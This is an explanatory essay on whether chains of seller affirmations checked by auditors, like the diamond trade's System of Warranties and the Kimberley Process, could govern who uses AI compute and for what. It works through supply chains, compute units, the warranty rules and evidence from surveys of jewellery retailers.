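# Can sellers' affirmations on invoices, checked by auditors, govern the use of AI compute?

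## What a chain of affirmations is, and what it would have to control in AI

A warranty chain is a way to police a trade by requiring every seller to sign a statement that the goods meet some condition. A seller may sign only if its own suppliers gave it the same statement. The diamond industry runs such a chain, the System of Warranties, to keep diamonds that finance wars out of jewellery shops.

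AI governance seems to have a similar problem. Governments want to know who uses AI compute (the capacity of specialised chips, owned or rented, to train and run AI models) and for what purpose. But the chips and their computing capacity pass through many firms in several countries before anyone trains a model. Whether those firms could police the trade in the same way, by signing affirmations for one another while auditors check the books, depends on what a seller can affirm and who can know whether it is true.

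### One parcel, three sellers

In an imaginary sale, a dealer in Antwerp sells 1,000 carats of polished diamonds to a wholesaler in New York. The invoice carries a set text that includes the words "The seller hereby guarantees that these diamonds are conflict free". The wholesaler sells 700 of the carats to a jewellery maker, with the same text on the invoice. The jewellery maker sets the stones in rings and sells the rings to a shop, again with the same text. The shop has never dealt with Antwerp, and quite possibly none of the three sellers has ever seen a mine. Each seller relies on the previous seller's statement, which is why the World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties*, the trade body's description of the scheme, calls it "a chain of warranties".

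An affirmation is a signed statement by a seller or customer that the thing transferred, or its use, meets a stated condition. Anyone who receives the goods or computing time is a transferee. If a transferee passes on what it received, it becomes the next signer.

The World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties Guidelines* (2018) tell firms to keep these invoices for at least three years and to have accountants match "warranties in and warranties out" every year. In this matching, called reconciliation, the auditor compares what the firm bought under affirmation with what it sold under affirmation and still holds. If the wholesaler started the year with no diamonds, bought 1,000 carats, sold 700 and has 300 left, the books balance. If it had sold 900 and still had 300 left, then 200 carats would have come from somewhere without an affirmation, and the auditor would ask about their source.

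Reconciliation is good at catching extra goods but much worse at catching a swap. If the wholesaler sells 200 clean carats off the books and replaces them with 200 dirty ones, the totals still balance. And if the dealer in Antwerp lied on the first invoice, later reconciliations won't catch the lie, because each auditor only compares documents with each other and, at best, with the weight of what is in the safe.

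The alternative is state verification, in which a government does the checking using its own powers, such as licences, inspections and customs seals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a strong version for chips. Manufacturers would log their output and sales in an international registry. Inspectors, sometimes arriving unannounced, would compare the entries with factory logs, shipping documents and the purchase records of large cloud firms. If a chip was missing from one set of records, inspectors might then find it in another set that its seller did not write.

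### Why leave the checking to the sellers?

The usual case for private checking begins with the fact that private firms already have the records. A cloud provider rents out processing time in its data centres and has to know how much each customer used in order to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes such firms as record keepers by technical necessity. It proposes that governments use them as they already use banks, which verify customers' identities to stop money laundering, and airlines, which check passengers and turn some of them away. A government inspector would have to start by asking the provider for the same files.

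Then there are borders. Large US companies design most AI chips, mostly Asian firms manufacture them, and the assembly of servers takes place in Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico, according to Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. No national inspectorate has a right of entry along that whole route. An invoice goes wherever the goods go. (It also goes to places where no prosecutor will care if it is false, so this argument is weaker than it first looks.)

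Inspectors are also scarce, and a government can make better use of them by working through a few large firms. Heim and colleagues note that one provider typically serves several AI developers, and that there are far fewer providers able to host the most advanced AI work than banks that already check customers for governments. A warranty chain for compute would also have very few signers at the top. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the industry, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators, the chips that do this work, at about 86 percent, and the top three cloud companies' share of their market at 63 percent.

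Finally, customers want secrecy. An AI developer's code and training data are valuable, so the developer would rather leave a usage record with a supplier that already has it than open its systems to officials. Heim and colleagues would in many cases let providers keep such records in-house until a legal authority has grounds to request them. But if a customer is allowed to withhold information from the state, it can probably withhold it from an auditor too.

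One reason to doubt this system is that everyone who signs makes money from the sale. Suppose a server maker earns $2 million on a shipment and would lose $20 million if a false affirmation were discovered. Considering money alone, the company would profit on average from signing falsely whenever the chance of discovery is below one in ten. Auditors are there to raise that chance, so the system depends heavily on what they can see.

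Along the chain, a seller who relies on a supplier's false statement spreads it without lying, and a seller who has suspicions has a commercial reason not to look into them. The jewellery trade magazine JCK reports that many in the diamond business seem to treat the invoice text like the licence terms for downloaded software, which people accept without thinking about what they are agreeing to. The magazine points out that the signature still binds them, but a signature given out of habit is poor evidence that anyone checked the claim.

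### From chip designer to customer

AI compute passes through more kinds of firm than the diamond parcel did. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the chip, and a manufacturer such as TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A server maker such as Dell, Hewlett Packard or Super Micro builds it into a server or a rack of servers, which it sells directly or through a reseller. Carpinelli and colleagues find server assembly much harder to trace than the earlier stages because it involves so many components and places. The buyer is a data-centre operator, which installs the racks, supplies power and cooling, and rents out the processing time. A cloud reseller may take some of that time in bulk and rent it to others. The final customer uses the time to train or run a model.

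Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a real example, a consignment from California. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, which builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (2,304 in all), to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. By October 2025 the racks were in place at an Indosat site in Jakarta, where they stayed. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, rented the computing. The US did not allow those chips to be sold to China, and none were sent there. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. A US rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now restricts exports to data centres that serve such customers on a large scale.

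In Jakarta, the chips stop changing hands and the operator starts selling their use as a service. Up to that point, a warranty chain for compute could look a lot like the one for diamonds, because each chip has a serial number and someone can check whether it is in the room. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the common billing unit for the service as the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one chip. GPU-hours can't be stored and counted at the end of the year, but an auditor can work out the most the operator could have sold (2,304 chips running all year give about 20 million GPU-hours) and compare that with the bills. However, the evidence for what happened in any of those hours is a log kept by the operator.

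Even the physical half of the route can involve several companies at a single data centre. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) describes a site in Abilene, Texas, where the startup Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the building. Oracle leases it for 15 years and was reportedly buying $40 billion of chips to put inside. OpenAI gets the computing. This leaves open which company should sign for the site, a question US officials also faced in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, guidance on a chip rule that Washington has since rescinded, notes that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the digital security and use the computing. An applicant who could not vouch for all of this might have to collect written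 assurances from the others, creating a small warranty chain.

Some AI developers get computing power without a sale, so there is no invoice to carry an affirmation. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so they receive bills from cloud companies. Google DeepMind gets its computing from its parent company. Roles also overlap: SpaceX trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A chain that works only through invoices between firms would cover Anthropic's rented chips and miss DeepMind's. Heim and colleagues see this gap and insist that a company should not escape oversight by classing its use as internal. To cover internal use, a warranty chain would need one division of a company to sign for another, which is weaker assurance than a signature between unrelated firms.

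### Counting compute

Any affirmation about compute needs a unit, and there are two in use. They measure different things.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the number of FLOP it takes. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it, in effect, as a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for comparing chips, reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at 8 bits, so its TPP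 is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each chip of the type in the Jakarta racks as 2.53 H100s, which makes the whole installation equivalent to about 5,830 H100s, or 92 million TPP. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for data centres serving Chinese companies at 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s.

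If the chips sustain 40 percent of their peak speed at 8 bits, together they perform about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a large model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At that speed, INF Tech would need nearly three and a half years to match Grok 4's training run, or about four months for a run that used a tenth of the compute.

TPP is a fixed property of the hardware, so a server maker can truthfully state it on an invoice. The FLOP total for a job depends on how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so no chip seller can state it. Developers often treat the total as proprietary even after the job is over, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

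### Origin, holder and use

An affirmation can concern where a thing came from, who holds it, or what someone will do with it. These are easy to confuse, especially when reasoning from the diamond example.

The diamond text is mainly about origin, which is settled before the first seller signs and cannot change afterwards. A false affirmation of origin is therefore false from the start, and an investigator can in principle find the shipment that proves it false. For AI chips, origin is the least interesting thing to affirm, because one firm supplies most of the market and the usual worry about a rack of Nvidia chips is where it is going.

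An auditor can check who holds the chips by visiting the data hall and reading the serial numbers, though servers counted in March can leave in April. Ownership can also be unclear. Tom's Hardware reports a claim that Aivres belongs partly to Inspur, a Chinese company on a US blacklist, and adds that Aivres does not disclose its ownership structure. Still, who holds the chips and who owns them are facts at the time of the audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as often necessary for verifying anything else about them, and treats what the chips are doing as a separate question.

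A customer's affirmation about how it will use the chips is the hardest to check, because it is a promise about the future. When the customer signs, an auditor has nothing yet to compare the promise with, and even a sincere customer may change its mind in six months. An auditor who knows that a firm holds ten thousand chips knows what the firm could do with them but little more, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions for users of an old one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other. Most of the world's AI chips were not used by the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at 20 to 30 percent at the end of 2025.

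A promise about how chips will be used also has to pass up the supply chain, from buyer to seller. A diamond seller can rest its affirmation of origin on its supplier's, because that information starts at the mine and moves down the chain with the stone. Information about a chip's use starts with the last customer. For a server maker to affirm anything about use, that customer must give a signed promise to the cloud reseller, the reseller to the operator, and the operator to the server maker. Often the server maker will have shipped the racks before that customer exists. Jakarta was unusually easy in this respect, because Aivres reportedly lined up INF Tech as the customer before Indosat bought anything.

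INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications. Indosat can check that INF Tech is a real company and that it pays for the racks it reserved. It is harder to check what the models INF Tech trains next year could be used for, which INF Tech itself may not know yet.

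## The diamond industry's System of Warranties, rule by rule

Governments track diamonds only while they are rough, and mainly when they cross a border. They do this through the Kimberley Process, a scheme that took effect in 2003, after rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone used diamonds to pay for their wars. The diamond industry created the System of Warranties to cover the rest of the supply chain, up to the jewellery shop.

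### Where the government certificates stop

The scheme's core document, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), has the exporting government issue a certificate for each shipment of rough diamonds and make sure the stones travel in a tamper-resistant container. The importing government checks the certificate and then confirms to the exporting authority how many parcels and carats arrived. Countries in the scheme may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside it.

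"Rough" here covers only stones that are unworked or have just been sawn, split or ground into a basic shape. A polished stone can cross any border without a Kimberley certificate. A stone cut in the country where it was mined never needs one, according to *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme and World Diamond Council System of Warranties* (2013), a guide that the Responsible Jewellery Council, a standards body, published for its members. Illicit diamonds can therefore enter the legal trade as polished stones, JCK notes.

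Sales inside a country are a second gap, because the scheme requires a certificate only when rough diamonds cross a border. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which made the scheme law in the EU, treats the bloc as one territory, so a dealer in Antwerp can sell rough diamonds to a dealer in Amsterdam with an invoice and no certificate.

In the EU, those invoices can then support the next government certificate. Suppose an Antwerp dealer buys rough stones from another Antwerp dealer, who imported them from Botswana, and wants to export them to India. The buyer needs a new EU certificate and must give "conclusive evidence" that the stones entered the EU lawfully. If the buyer belongs to a diamond organisation on an official EU list, the authority may accept a signed declaration as that evidence, so the certificate that reaches the Indian importer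 may rest partly on what one Antwerp dealer told another. Officials still check that the contents of the container match the new certificate, either by opening every container or by picking out the riskier ones. They can weigh the stones and estimate their value, but they can't tell which mine the stones came from. The authorities' monthly reports have to give the country of origin only "where known".

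The Kimberley governments expected the diamond industry to have its own checks. A single sentence in the core document describes a voluntary system of warranties with "verification by independent auditors of individual companies" and "internal penalties set by industry", for the stated purpose of helping governments trace transactions in rough diamonds. That sentence begins "Participants understand that", while the governments' own tasks begin "Each Participant should", so it records an expectation and does not require any government to make sure the industry meets it. The sentence does not cover polished diamonds, but the industry chose to extend the warranties to them.

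### The words on the invoice

In both the old and the revised warranty texts, the seller declares that the diamonds come from legitimate sources "not involved in funding conflict" and guarantees that they are conflict free. The old text, which dealers used from 2003, also gave the grounds for the guarantee: "based on personal knowledge and/or written guarantees provided by the supplier". Because of the "and/or", a supplier's guarantee was enough by itself, so a wholesaler could honestly sign while knowing nothing about a stone except that the supplier's invoice carried the warranty.

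The revised text replaces those grounds with a statement that the seller "confirms adherence to the WDC SoW Guidelines", which the World Diamond Council issued in 2018. It also adds "corresponding national laws" to the United Nations resolutions, which were all the old text referred to.

The guarantee looks stronger without the phrase about grounds, and an aggrieved buyer might find it easier to enforce. But the seller knows no more than before and still relies on the previous seller's warranty. "Personal knowledge" still appears in the glossary of the guidelines, where the World Diamond Council defines it as an informed decision based on a firm's due diligence policy, so a dealer can have personal knowledge of a diamond's origin without ever having been there.

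The same glossary entry covers stones that come with no earlier warranty, such as recycled diamonds. The firm that receives them has to do the due diligence, and in effect a new chain of warranties starts with it.

The reference to national laws is less clear. The guidelines define national law as the law of the country where the seller writes the invoice, so a stone that passes through four countries may carry four warranties that refer to different laws. "Corresponding" could also mean only laws that implement United Nations resolutions, which would exclude national measures not based on such a resolution, such as the bans on Russian diamonds.

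The World Diamond Council wants firms to copy the revised text word for word, because changes might weaken the promise as it moves down the chain. It was less strict with the old text. *How to implement the SoW*, its instructions for firms, uses "in conformance with" United Nations resolutions, while another council page uses "in compliance with".

"Conflict free" has a narrower meaning than a shopper might think. The Kimberley definition of conflict diamonds covers rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* notes that violence by government forces falls outside it. If soldiers beat miners off a diamond field and the state then sells the stones, a seller can truthfully call them conflict free. On 30 November 2026, the council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, urged the Kimberley governments to widen the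 definition, after years of failed attempts to do so.

### What a firm has to do

Under the 2018 guidelines, a firm's duties start before it buys anything. It should trade only with companies that put the warranty on their invoices. It should refuse diamonds from suspect sources and unknown suppliers, and rough diamonds from countries outside the Kimberley Process. If a government has warned that conflict diamonds are coming out of a region, the firm should not buy diamonds there unless they were exported under Kimberley rules. It must also make sure employees who buy and sell diamonds know these restrictions.

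These rules on buying account for most of the system's reach, because if enough buyers refuse stones without the warranty text, a dealer who won't sign it has hardly anyone to sell to.

The firm then puts the warranty on its own invoices whenever it sells to another business. The warranty also goes on memos, the documents that accompany stones a dealer sends out on approval before any sale. The chain ends with the retailer, which receives the warranty from its supplier but, according to the Responsible Jewellery Council's guide, does not put it on the customer's invoice.

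Next the firm files both the warranties it received and the warranties it gave. The World Diamond Council's guidelines and the EU regulation set a minimum of three years for keeping these documents. An annex to the Kimberley core document recommends that national law require rough-diamond traders to keep daily records of clients' names and licence numbers and the amount and value of the stones, and to retain them for five years. The Responsible Jewellery Council also asks its members to keep records for five years. Under the three-year rule, a dealer who has held a stone for four years may have thrown away the only paper that supports its warranty.

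The firm must then reconcile the two sets once a year. The penalty for breaking any of these rules is expulsion from industry organisations, which could hurt the firm. The system is formally voluntary, but the World Diamond Council's *Toolkit to Assist Implementation of WDC’s Revised System of Warranties Nearing Completion*, an article from early 2020, calls that word largely a misnomer. Every exchange in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses requires its members to use the warranties, as do the member bodies of the manufacturers' association. The mining companies De Beers and Alrosa and the retailer Signet wrote the system into their own sourcing rules. Stephane Fischler, then the council's president, told JCK that financial institutions would not honour an invoice without the warranty text.

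But trade bodies can expel a member only after someone finds a breach. The guidelines state that these bodies "cannot be held responsible for monitoring" how each firm applies the system, so they have no duty to look for breaches. The EU regulation is stricter with the organisations it lists. If their own inquiry finds a serious violation, they must expel the member, publicise the expulsion and notify the European Commission.

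Cecilia Gardner, a former general counsel of the World Diamond Council, told JCK that a buyer could also sue a seller who gives a false warranty. JCK knew of no one who had sued over a false warranty or taken one to arbitration at a diamond exchange. False warranties may be rare, but a buyer who discovers one has a good reason to keep quiet, because by then the buyer has probably resold some of the stones with a signed warranty making the same claim.

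### The reform of 2018 to 2021

The World Diamond Council began a review in 2017 and published the guidelines in 2018, but it did not launch the revised system until 21 September 2021. In early 2020 it had expected all new transactions to carry the revised text by 2023. It eventually gave firms until September 2024 for purchases of rough diamonds and until September 2026 for everything else, according to its *Introduction to the System of Warranties*. Since 21 September 2026 the council has recognised only the revised declaration. *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing* (Nkomfe, 2026) reported that deadline in July 2026.

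Under the old system, a firm had little to do beyond printing the warranty sentence, as IDEX Online's *New World Diamond Council Warranty Rules Take Effect* explains. The main practical change is that a firm must now register on a website and complete a self-assessment before it may use the text, and must repeat the assessment every year. The questions depend on the firm's size, place in the supply chain and trade body memberships. The firm then downloads a PDF of its answers with a unique identification number, which it can show to business partners or print on invoices.

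The council's instructions go straight from the "Submit" button to the download. They include no step at which anyone compares the answers with evidence, yet they describe the number as proof of the company's compliance. What it proves is that somebody at the company filled in the form. The World Diamond Council also tells firms that it treats their answers as proprietary and retains only the data it needs for registration and for choosing the questions. If so, it couldn't go back and check a suspicious answer. (Its introduction to the system describes the website as a future database on firms' compliance, which is hard to square with that.)

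The reform also widened what a seller promises. By confirming that it adheres to the guidelines, a firm signs up to United Nations principles on business and human rights, the International Labour Organization's declaration on rights at work, the United Nations convention against corruption and international recommendations against money laundering. But the wording of the guidelines is much softer. Firms "should" respect human rights, but they are only "encouraged to" avoid forced labour, reject the worst forms of child labour, apply zero tolerance towards bribery and identify their business partners. A firm that ignores the practices it is encouraged to follow may still be able to say that it adheres.

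The new commitments are also a different kind of claim from the old one. A diamond's origin is fixed, but whether a polishing workshop uses forced labour can change from one year to the next. A buyer can rely on its supplier's statement when it passes on the claim about origin, but it is responsible for checking the claim about labour in its own workshop.

Defenders of the self-assessment make modest claims for it. Gardner called the new language "more of an educational effort", and Edward Asscher, the council's president at the launch, told JCK that most diamond dealers were just trying to make a living and rarely thought about such principles. A yearly questionnaire may well teach a small dealer what to look out for, but it gives the dealer's customers very little new evidence.

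### Who has to have an audit

Accounts of the system differ on whether an independent auditor has to check the warranties. JCK reported that one was supposed to check them every year. The World Diamond Council's 2020 article describes the old rule as a recommendation that a company's own auditors match the warranties each year. Under the 2018 guidelines, the company reconciles its warranties "as part of its self-assessment" and uses external auditors only "if applicable under national law". The council's later introduction calls the revised system "a global mechanism, not a standard" and concludes that "it is not audited".

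The council reasons that an auditable standard needs measurable benchmarks. This is a fair argument about a promise to respect human rights, which an auditor would struggle to measure in a two-person trading firm. But it is a weak one about invoices, because an auditor can add up the carats on them, and the guidelines call for firms to have someone do so.

Other rules do require some firms to use an outside auditor. In the EU, an organisation that wants a place on the official list must make its members instruct an independent auditor. The auditor must certify that the member's records are accurate, and either that the audit found no transactions that broke the rules or that any that did were reported to the authorities. This requirement covers only rough diamonds. Belgium went further and made the warranties part of a company's annual audit by law.

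The Responsible Jewellery Council's *Code of Practices Standard* (2024) requires every commercial member to pass a third-party audit, and members that buy or sell diamonds must also adopt the System of Warranties. The 2013 rule was more exact because it required an independent auditor to reconcile the warranty invoices every year. The 2024 clause on warranties no longer mentions a yearly audit, although a separate clause requires an independent accountant to audit or review the member's financial accounts every year. On its website, the World Diamond Council automatically recognises firms that comply with the code as meeting the minimum requirements of the warranties, so the two schemes rely on each other.

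| Rules | Firms covered | Who checks the warranties | Records kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* | Traders in rough diamonds | Independent auditors, within a voluntary industry system | 5 years (recommended) |
| Council of the European Union, 2002 text | Members of listed organisations, for rough diamonds | An independent auditor | 3 years |
| World Diamond Council, 2018 guidelines | All firms that use the revised text | The firm itself, plus external auditors where national law requires them | 3 years |
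| Responsible Jewellery Council, 2013 rule (replaced) | Its members that handle diamonds | An independent auditor, every year | 5 years |
| Responsible Jewellery Council, 2024 code | Its members that buy or sell diamonds | A third-party auditor, for certification | 5 years |

A wholesaler can therefore use the warranty with no outside check if it deals only in polished stones, does not belong to the Responsible Jewellery Council and works in a country without a law like Belgium's. Polished stones, unlike rough ones, also have no government certificate.

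Few people see the results of a check, also. Government agencies can ask for a firm's records, and a company may have to present them when a Kimberley review team visits. EU authorities can demand any information they need to judge how well the system works, and they report their assessment to the Commission every year. The next buyer sees the sentence on the invoice and, if the seller chooses, the self-assessment. Neither the guidelines nor the EU regulation gives that buyer a right to see the reconciliation.

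Campaigners have objected to this since the reform began. Joanne Lebert, executive director of the non-governmental organisation IMPACT, told JCK that "independent third-party auditing" of the statements was needed. Asscher answered that many small and medium firms can't afford long audits. The cost is real, but the EU regulation applies its audit rule to members of listed organisations even if they are individual traders, and counting a small dealer's invoices should be a small job.

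### One dealer's year in carats

How much an audit would add depends on what the count can show. An imaginary Antwerp dealer trades rough diamonds, sends some to a cutter and sells the polished stones. During the year the dealer buys 1,000 carats of rough under warranty. Of these, 600 come straight from Botswana with a Kimberley certificate, and 400 come from another Antwerp dealer in a parcel of mixed origin (stones from two or more countries).

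Cutting a rough diamond removes much of its weight. The share that remains depends on the stone. This example assumes 40 percent, so 700 carats of rough become 280 carats of polished.

| Carats | Rough | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| In stock on 1 January | 200 | 50 |
| Bought under warranty | 1,000 | 170 |
| Sent to the cutter | −700 | |
| Received from the cutter | | +280 |
| Sold under warranty | −300 | −420 |
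| In stock on 31 December | 200 | 80 |

Both columns balance. The auditor can check the dealer's books against a government-issued certificate for the 600 carats from Botswana, but only against the other dealer's invoice for the 400 carats of mixed origin. Under the guidelines, traders should be able to trace all their rough diamonds to imports with valid certificates, but any certificates for the mixed parcel are in someone else's files.

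Now suppose the dealer also buys 100 carats of polished stones from a seller who gives no warranty, and sells them with the usual text. Warranted sales of polished rise to 520 carats. Those sales and the 80 carats still in the safe total 600 carats, but the opening stock, the purchases under warranty and the cutter's output total only 500, so the auditor sees that 100 carats have no source. The dealer could try to close the gap by understating the stock, but weighing the stock would reveal this. Understating the stock is easier when stones are out on memo, because they are in a customer's safe and the auditor has to ask the customer about them.

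A dealer can also hide a smaller fraud in the weight lost in cutting. If the auditor would accept a yield of up to 45 percent, the dealer can record 315 carats from the cutter instead of 280. The dealer can then add 35 carats of unwarranted polished stones, about 8 percent of what the dealer would then sell, and the books still balance. An independent cutter's weight records would expose the false figure, but a dealer who owns the workshop writes both sets of records.

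The dealer could also get warranties by buying cheap stones. Suppose the dealer buys 100 carats of poor-quality rough diamonds with genuine warranties at $10 a carat, throws them away and sells 100 carats of conflict diamonds at $300 a carat. The carats bought and sold match, but $1,000 of stock has become $30,000 of sales without any cutting. The guidelines call for records of value as well as amount, so an auditor who checks both should notice, unless the supplier agreed to write a higher price on the invoice.

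No version of the count can detect a false warranty from further up the chain. Suppose 60 of the 400 carats in the mixed parcel were conflict diamonds and the supplier's warranty was false. The dealer enters 400 carats bought under warranty, which matches the invoice, so every total is the same as if the warranty were true. The dealer then mixes the parcel with the rest of the rough, 1,200 carats in all, and conflict diamonds make up 5 percent of the pile. If they are spread evenly, 15 carats of them leave with the rough that the dealer sells, 10 stay in the safe and 35 go to the cutter, who turns them into 14 carats of polished diamonds.

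A year later an investigator exposes the supplier. The dealer can find the false invoice within minutes but can't identify the stones it covered. Under the Kimberley definitions, which the Council of the European Union attached to its regulation, a parcel is a set of diamonds packed together and "not individualised". To be sure of getting back every conflict stone it sold, the dealer would have to recall all 300 carats of rough and all 420 carats of polished.

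## What the diamond warranties achieved in practice

The first outside evidence on whether firms used the warranties came from campaigners who went into jewellery shops and asked. They learned a fair amount about how seriously retailers took the system in its early years, but nothing about whether the warranties were true.

### What the surveys asked

In January 2004, a year after the industry promised to use the warranties, pairs of investigators from the campaign group Global Witness posed as shoppers in jewellery shops in four US cities. They made 33 visits to 30 retailers, from independent shops to international luxury chains. The group also wrote to each retailer's head office and followed up by telephone. Global Witness' *Broken Vows* (2004) reports that 25 of the 30 companies sent nothing in writing about their policy. Sales staff were well informed about the policy and the warranties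 on only four of the visits. Global Witness warned readers not to extrapolate from these results to the whole trade.

Global Witness and Amnesty International's *Déjà Vu* (2004) describes a larger survey that followed that summer. The two groups wrote to 85 major retailers, 21 in the UK and 64 in the US, and 48 never answered in writing. Of the 37 that did, 32 said they were using the warranties, but 30 gave too little detail about how they did so to satisfy the campaigners. Seven enclosed samples, such as invoices or agreements with suppliers.

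Amnesty members also visited 579 shops, this time saying who they were. In the UK, 54 percent of 333 shops said they had a written policy on conflict diamonds, but only 18 percent could produce a copy. In the US, volunteers visited 246 shops on a single day, and 59 percent would not discuss whether they had a policy. Six days earlier, the main US trade association had told its members to answer such questions promptly.

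Letters like these mostly measure how willing a head office is to answer campaigners. A company that did not reply could still have had a complete file of warranties, and Global Witness and Amnesty concede that some of these companies probably had policies. The shop visits measured what sales staff knew, which is relevant to the industry's accepted duty to inform its employees but is poor evidence about invoices. Some of the questions also covered practices that the rules did not require. The chain of warranties ends with the retailer, who does not owe the shopper one, so the finding that only 13 percent of the US shops gave customers a warranty as standard practice does not show that the rest broke the rules.

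Amnesty International UK and Global Witness ran the 2007 survey of 42 leading UK retailers. Amnesty reports that 31 percent did not respond, and that 79 percent of those that did (about 23 of 29) said they had no auditing procedures to combat the trade in conflict diamonds. The industry had promised in 2003 that companies' own auditors would reconcile the warranties every year, so these firms seem to have admitted that they were not doing it. Some of them may have taken "auditing" to mean a visit from an outside auditor, which would make the admission less serious.

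A 2004 trade survey of JCK's panel of jewellers had more favourable results. Sixty percent said they trained employees or required them to know about conflict diamonds, and just over half said at least three quarters of their diamonds came with warranties. Matthew Runci, then executive director of the World Diamond Council, considered this much better than the Global Witness results but still "not good enough". JCK does not report how many jewellers took part, and nobody checked what they said about their own conduct.

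Even so, in the system's second year only 45 percent of the panel required suppliers to put the notice on their invoices, although the system relies on buyers refusing diamonds that lack it. One jeweller had asked for the notice and not received it. Buyers were under little pressure from customers, since about 95 percent said shoppers rarely or never mentioned the subject. Buyers may well have become stricter since. Gardner, the World Diamond Council's former counsel, later told JCK that very few people would buy diamonds without the warranty.

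None of the surveys tested whether any warranty was true. That would have required tracing a stone's invoices from the shop back through the jewellery maker, the wholesaler and the cutter to a Kimberley certificate, and checking at each step that the weights and dates matched. Campaigners had no right to see those records. They could ask about a shop's policy and staff training, but the answers did not show whether the shop sold conflict diamonds.

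### The missing cases

People have long complained that nobody strictly policed the warranties. Gardner replies that a warranty is a term of the sale, so a buyer can sue over a false one, just as they could if a parcel sold as diamonds contained imitations. Fischler, the council's former president, added that a diamond exchange would mediate if the buyer could prove a breach.

This is probably right as law, but it has little effect on the trade in conflict diamonds. A buyer who receives imitations has lost money and can prove it with a cheap test, but no test identifies conflict diamonds, and the buyer can resell them for the full price. The people harmed by a false warranty live near the mine and have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

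In September 2004 the International Diamond Manufacturers Association told Global Witness that its member organisations could expel violators but had not found any. The association added that it had no investigative powers. The World Diamond Council, answering the same inquiry, wrote that its member bodies "all have methods to ensure compliance", but did not describe them.

Ahmed bin Sulayem, who runs Dubai's commodities trading centre and has chaired the Kimberley Process, is one of the scheme's most energetic defenders. Twenty years later, he makes a bolder claim in *Indispensable integrity*, that failure to comply with the warranties results in expulsion from diamond exchanges and legal action. He gives no example. JCK knew of no such lawsuit, and the campaigners, who had every reason to publicise one, do not mention any. None of these critics or defenders names a court case, expulsion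 or published audit that concerned a false warranty. Arbitration at an exchange may be private, so there could be cases that outsiders never heard of.

The nearest thing to a documented audit is one that De Beers described to Global Witness and Amnesty International in 2004. Its financial auditors, Deloitte and Touche, reconciled its stocks by carat weight at the start and end of the year and reviewed all its sales invoices. The two groups mention no discrepancy. So a large company could do the full count within two years of the system's launch, but few of the retailers that wrote back described any audit.

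The absence of cases is hard to interpret. Bin Sulayem puts conflict diamonds at less than 1 percent of the market today. Suppose the true share is a tenth of that, or one carat in a thousand, in a trade of 10 million carats a year. Then 10,000 carats of conflict diamonds would be on sale every year, and any that reached a shop through the warranted trade would have collected several false warranties. If bodies with the power to expel members have not caught a false warranty in two decades, either the real number is much smaller than this or their checks hardly ever find anything. Defenders of the warranties would prefer the first explanation, but nobody has done the audits that could show which is right.

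### Why Global Witness left

Global Witness helped create the Kimberley Process and was an official observer from 2003 until 2011, when it withdrew, citing the cases of Zimbabwe, Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela. It objected to the governments' scheme, but the industry's warranties share that scheme's weaknesses because they use the same definition of a conflict diamond and depend on the same certificates.

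In Zimbabwe, the weakness was the Kimberley definition of conflict diamonds, which covered violence by rebels but not by soldiers. The army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners. The government then granted concessions to several companies, some with ties to senior figures in the ruling party, and the Kimberley Process authorised exports from two companies operating there. Because the stones fell outside the definition, an auditor would have had to pass a parcel of them even after learning its full history.

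Rebels in Côte d'Ivoire held diamond fields in the north, and their stones met the definition, so a wider definition would not have helped. A warranty on such a stone was false, but nobody could pick the stone out once a trader had mixed it with clean ones. For this reason, Global Witness accused the scheme of having become "an accomplice to diamond laundering". Even a perfect system for tracing stones would have made no difference at Marange, because the stones there fell outside the definition.

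(Venezuela fits neither description. Global Witness accused its government of breaking the rules openly for years while the other governments did nothing serious about it.)

Serial numbers make mixing less of a problem for AI chips than it is for diamonds, but the problem of definition is just as serious. Someone has to define which uses of AI compute a warranty rules out, and if governments do so, they may well exempt their own uses.

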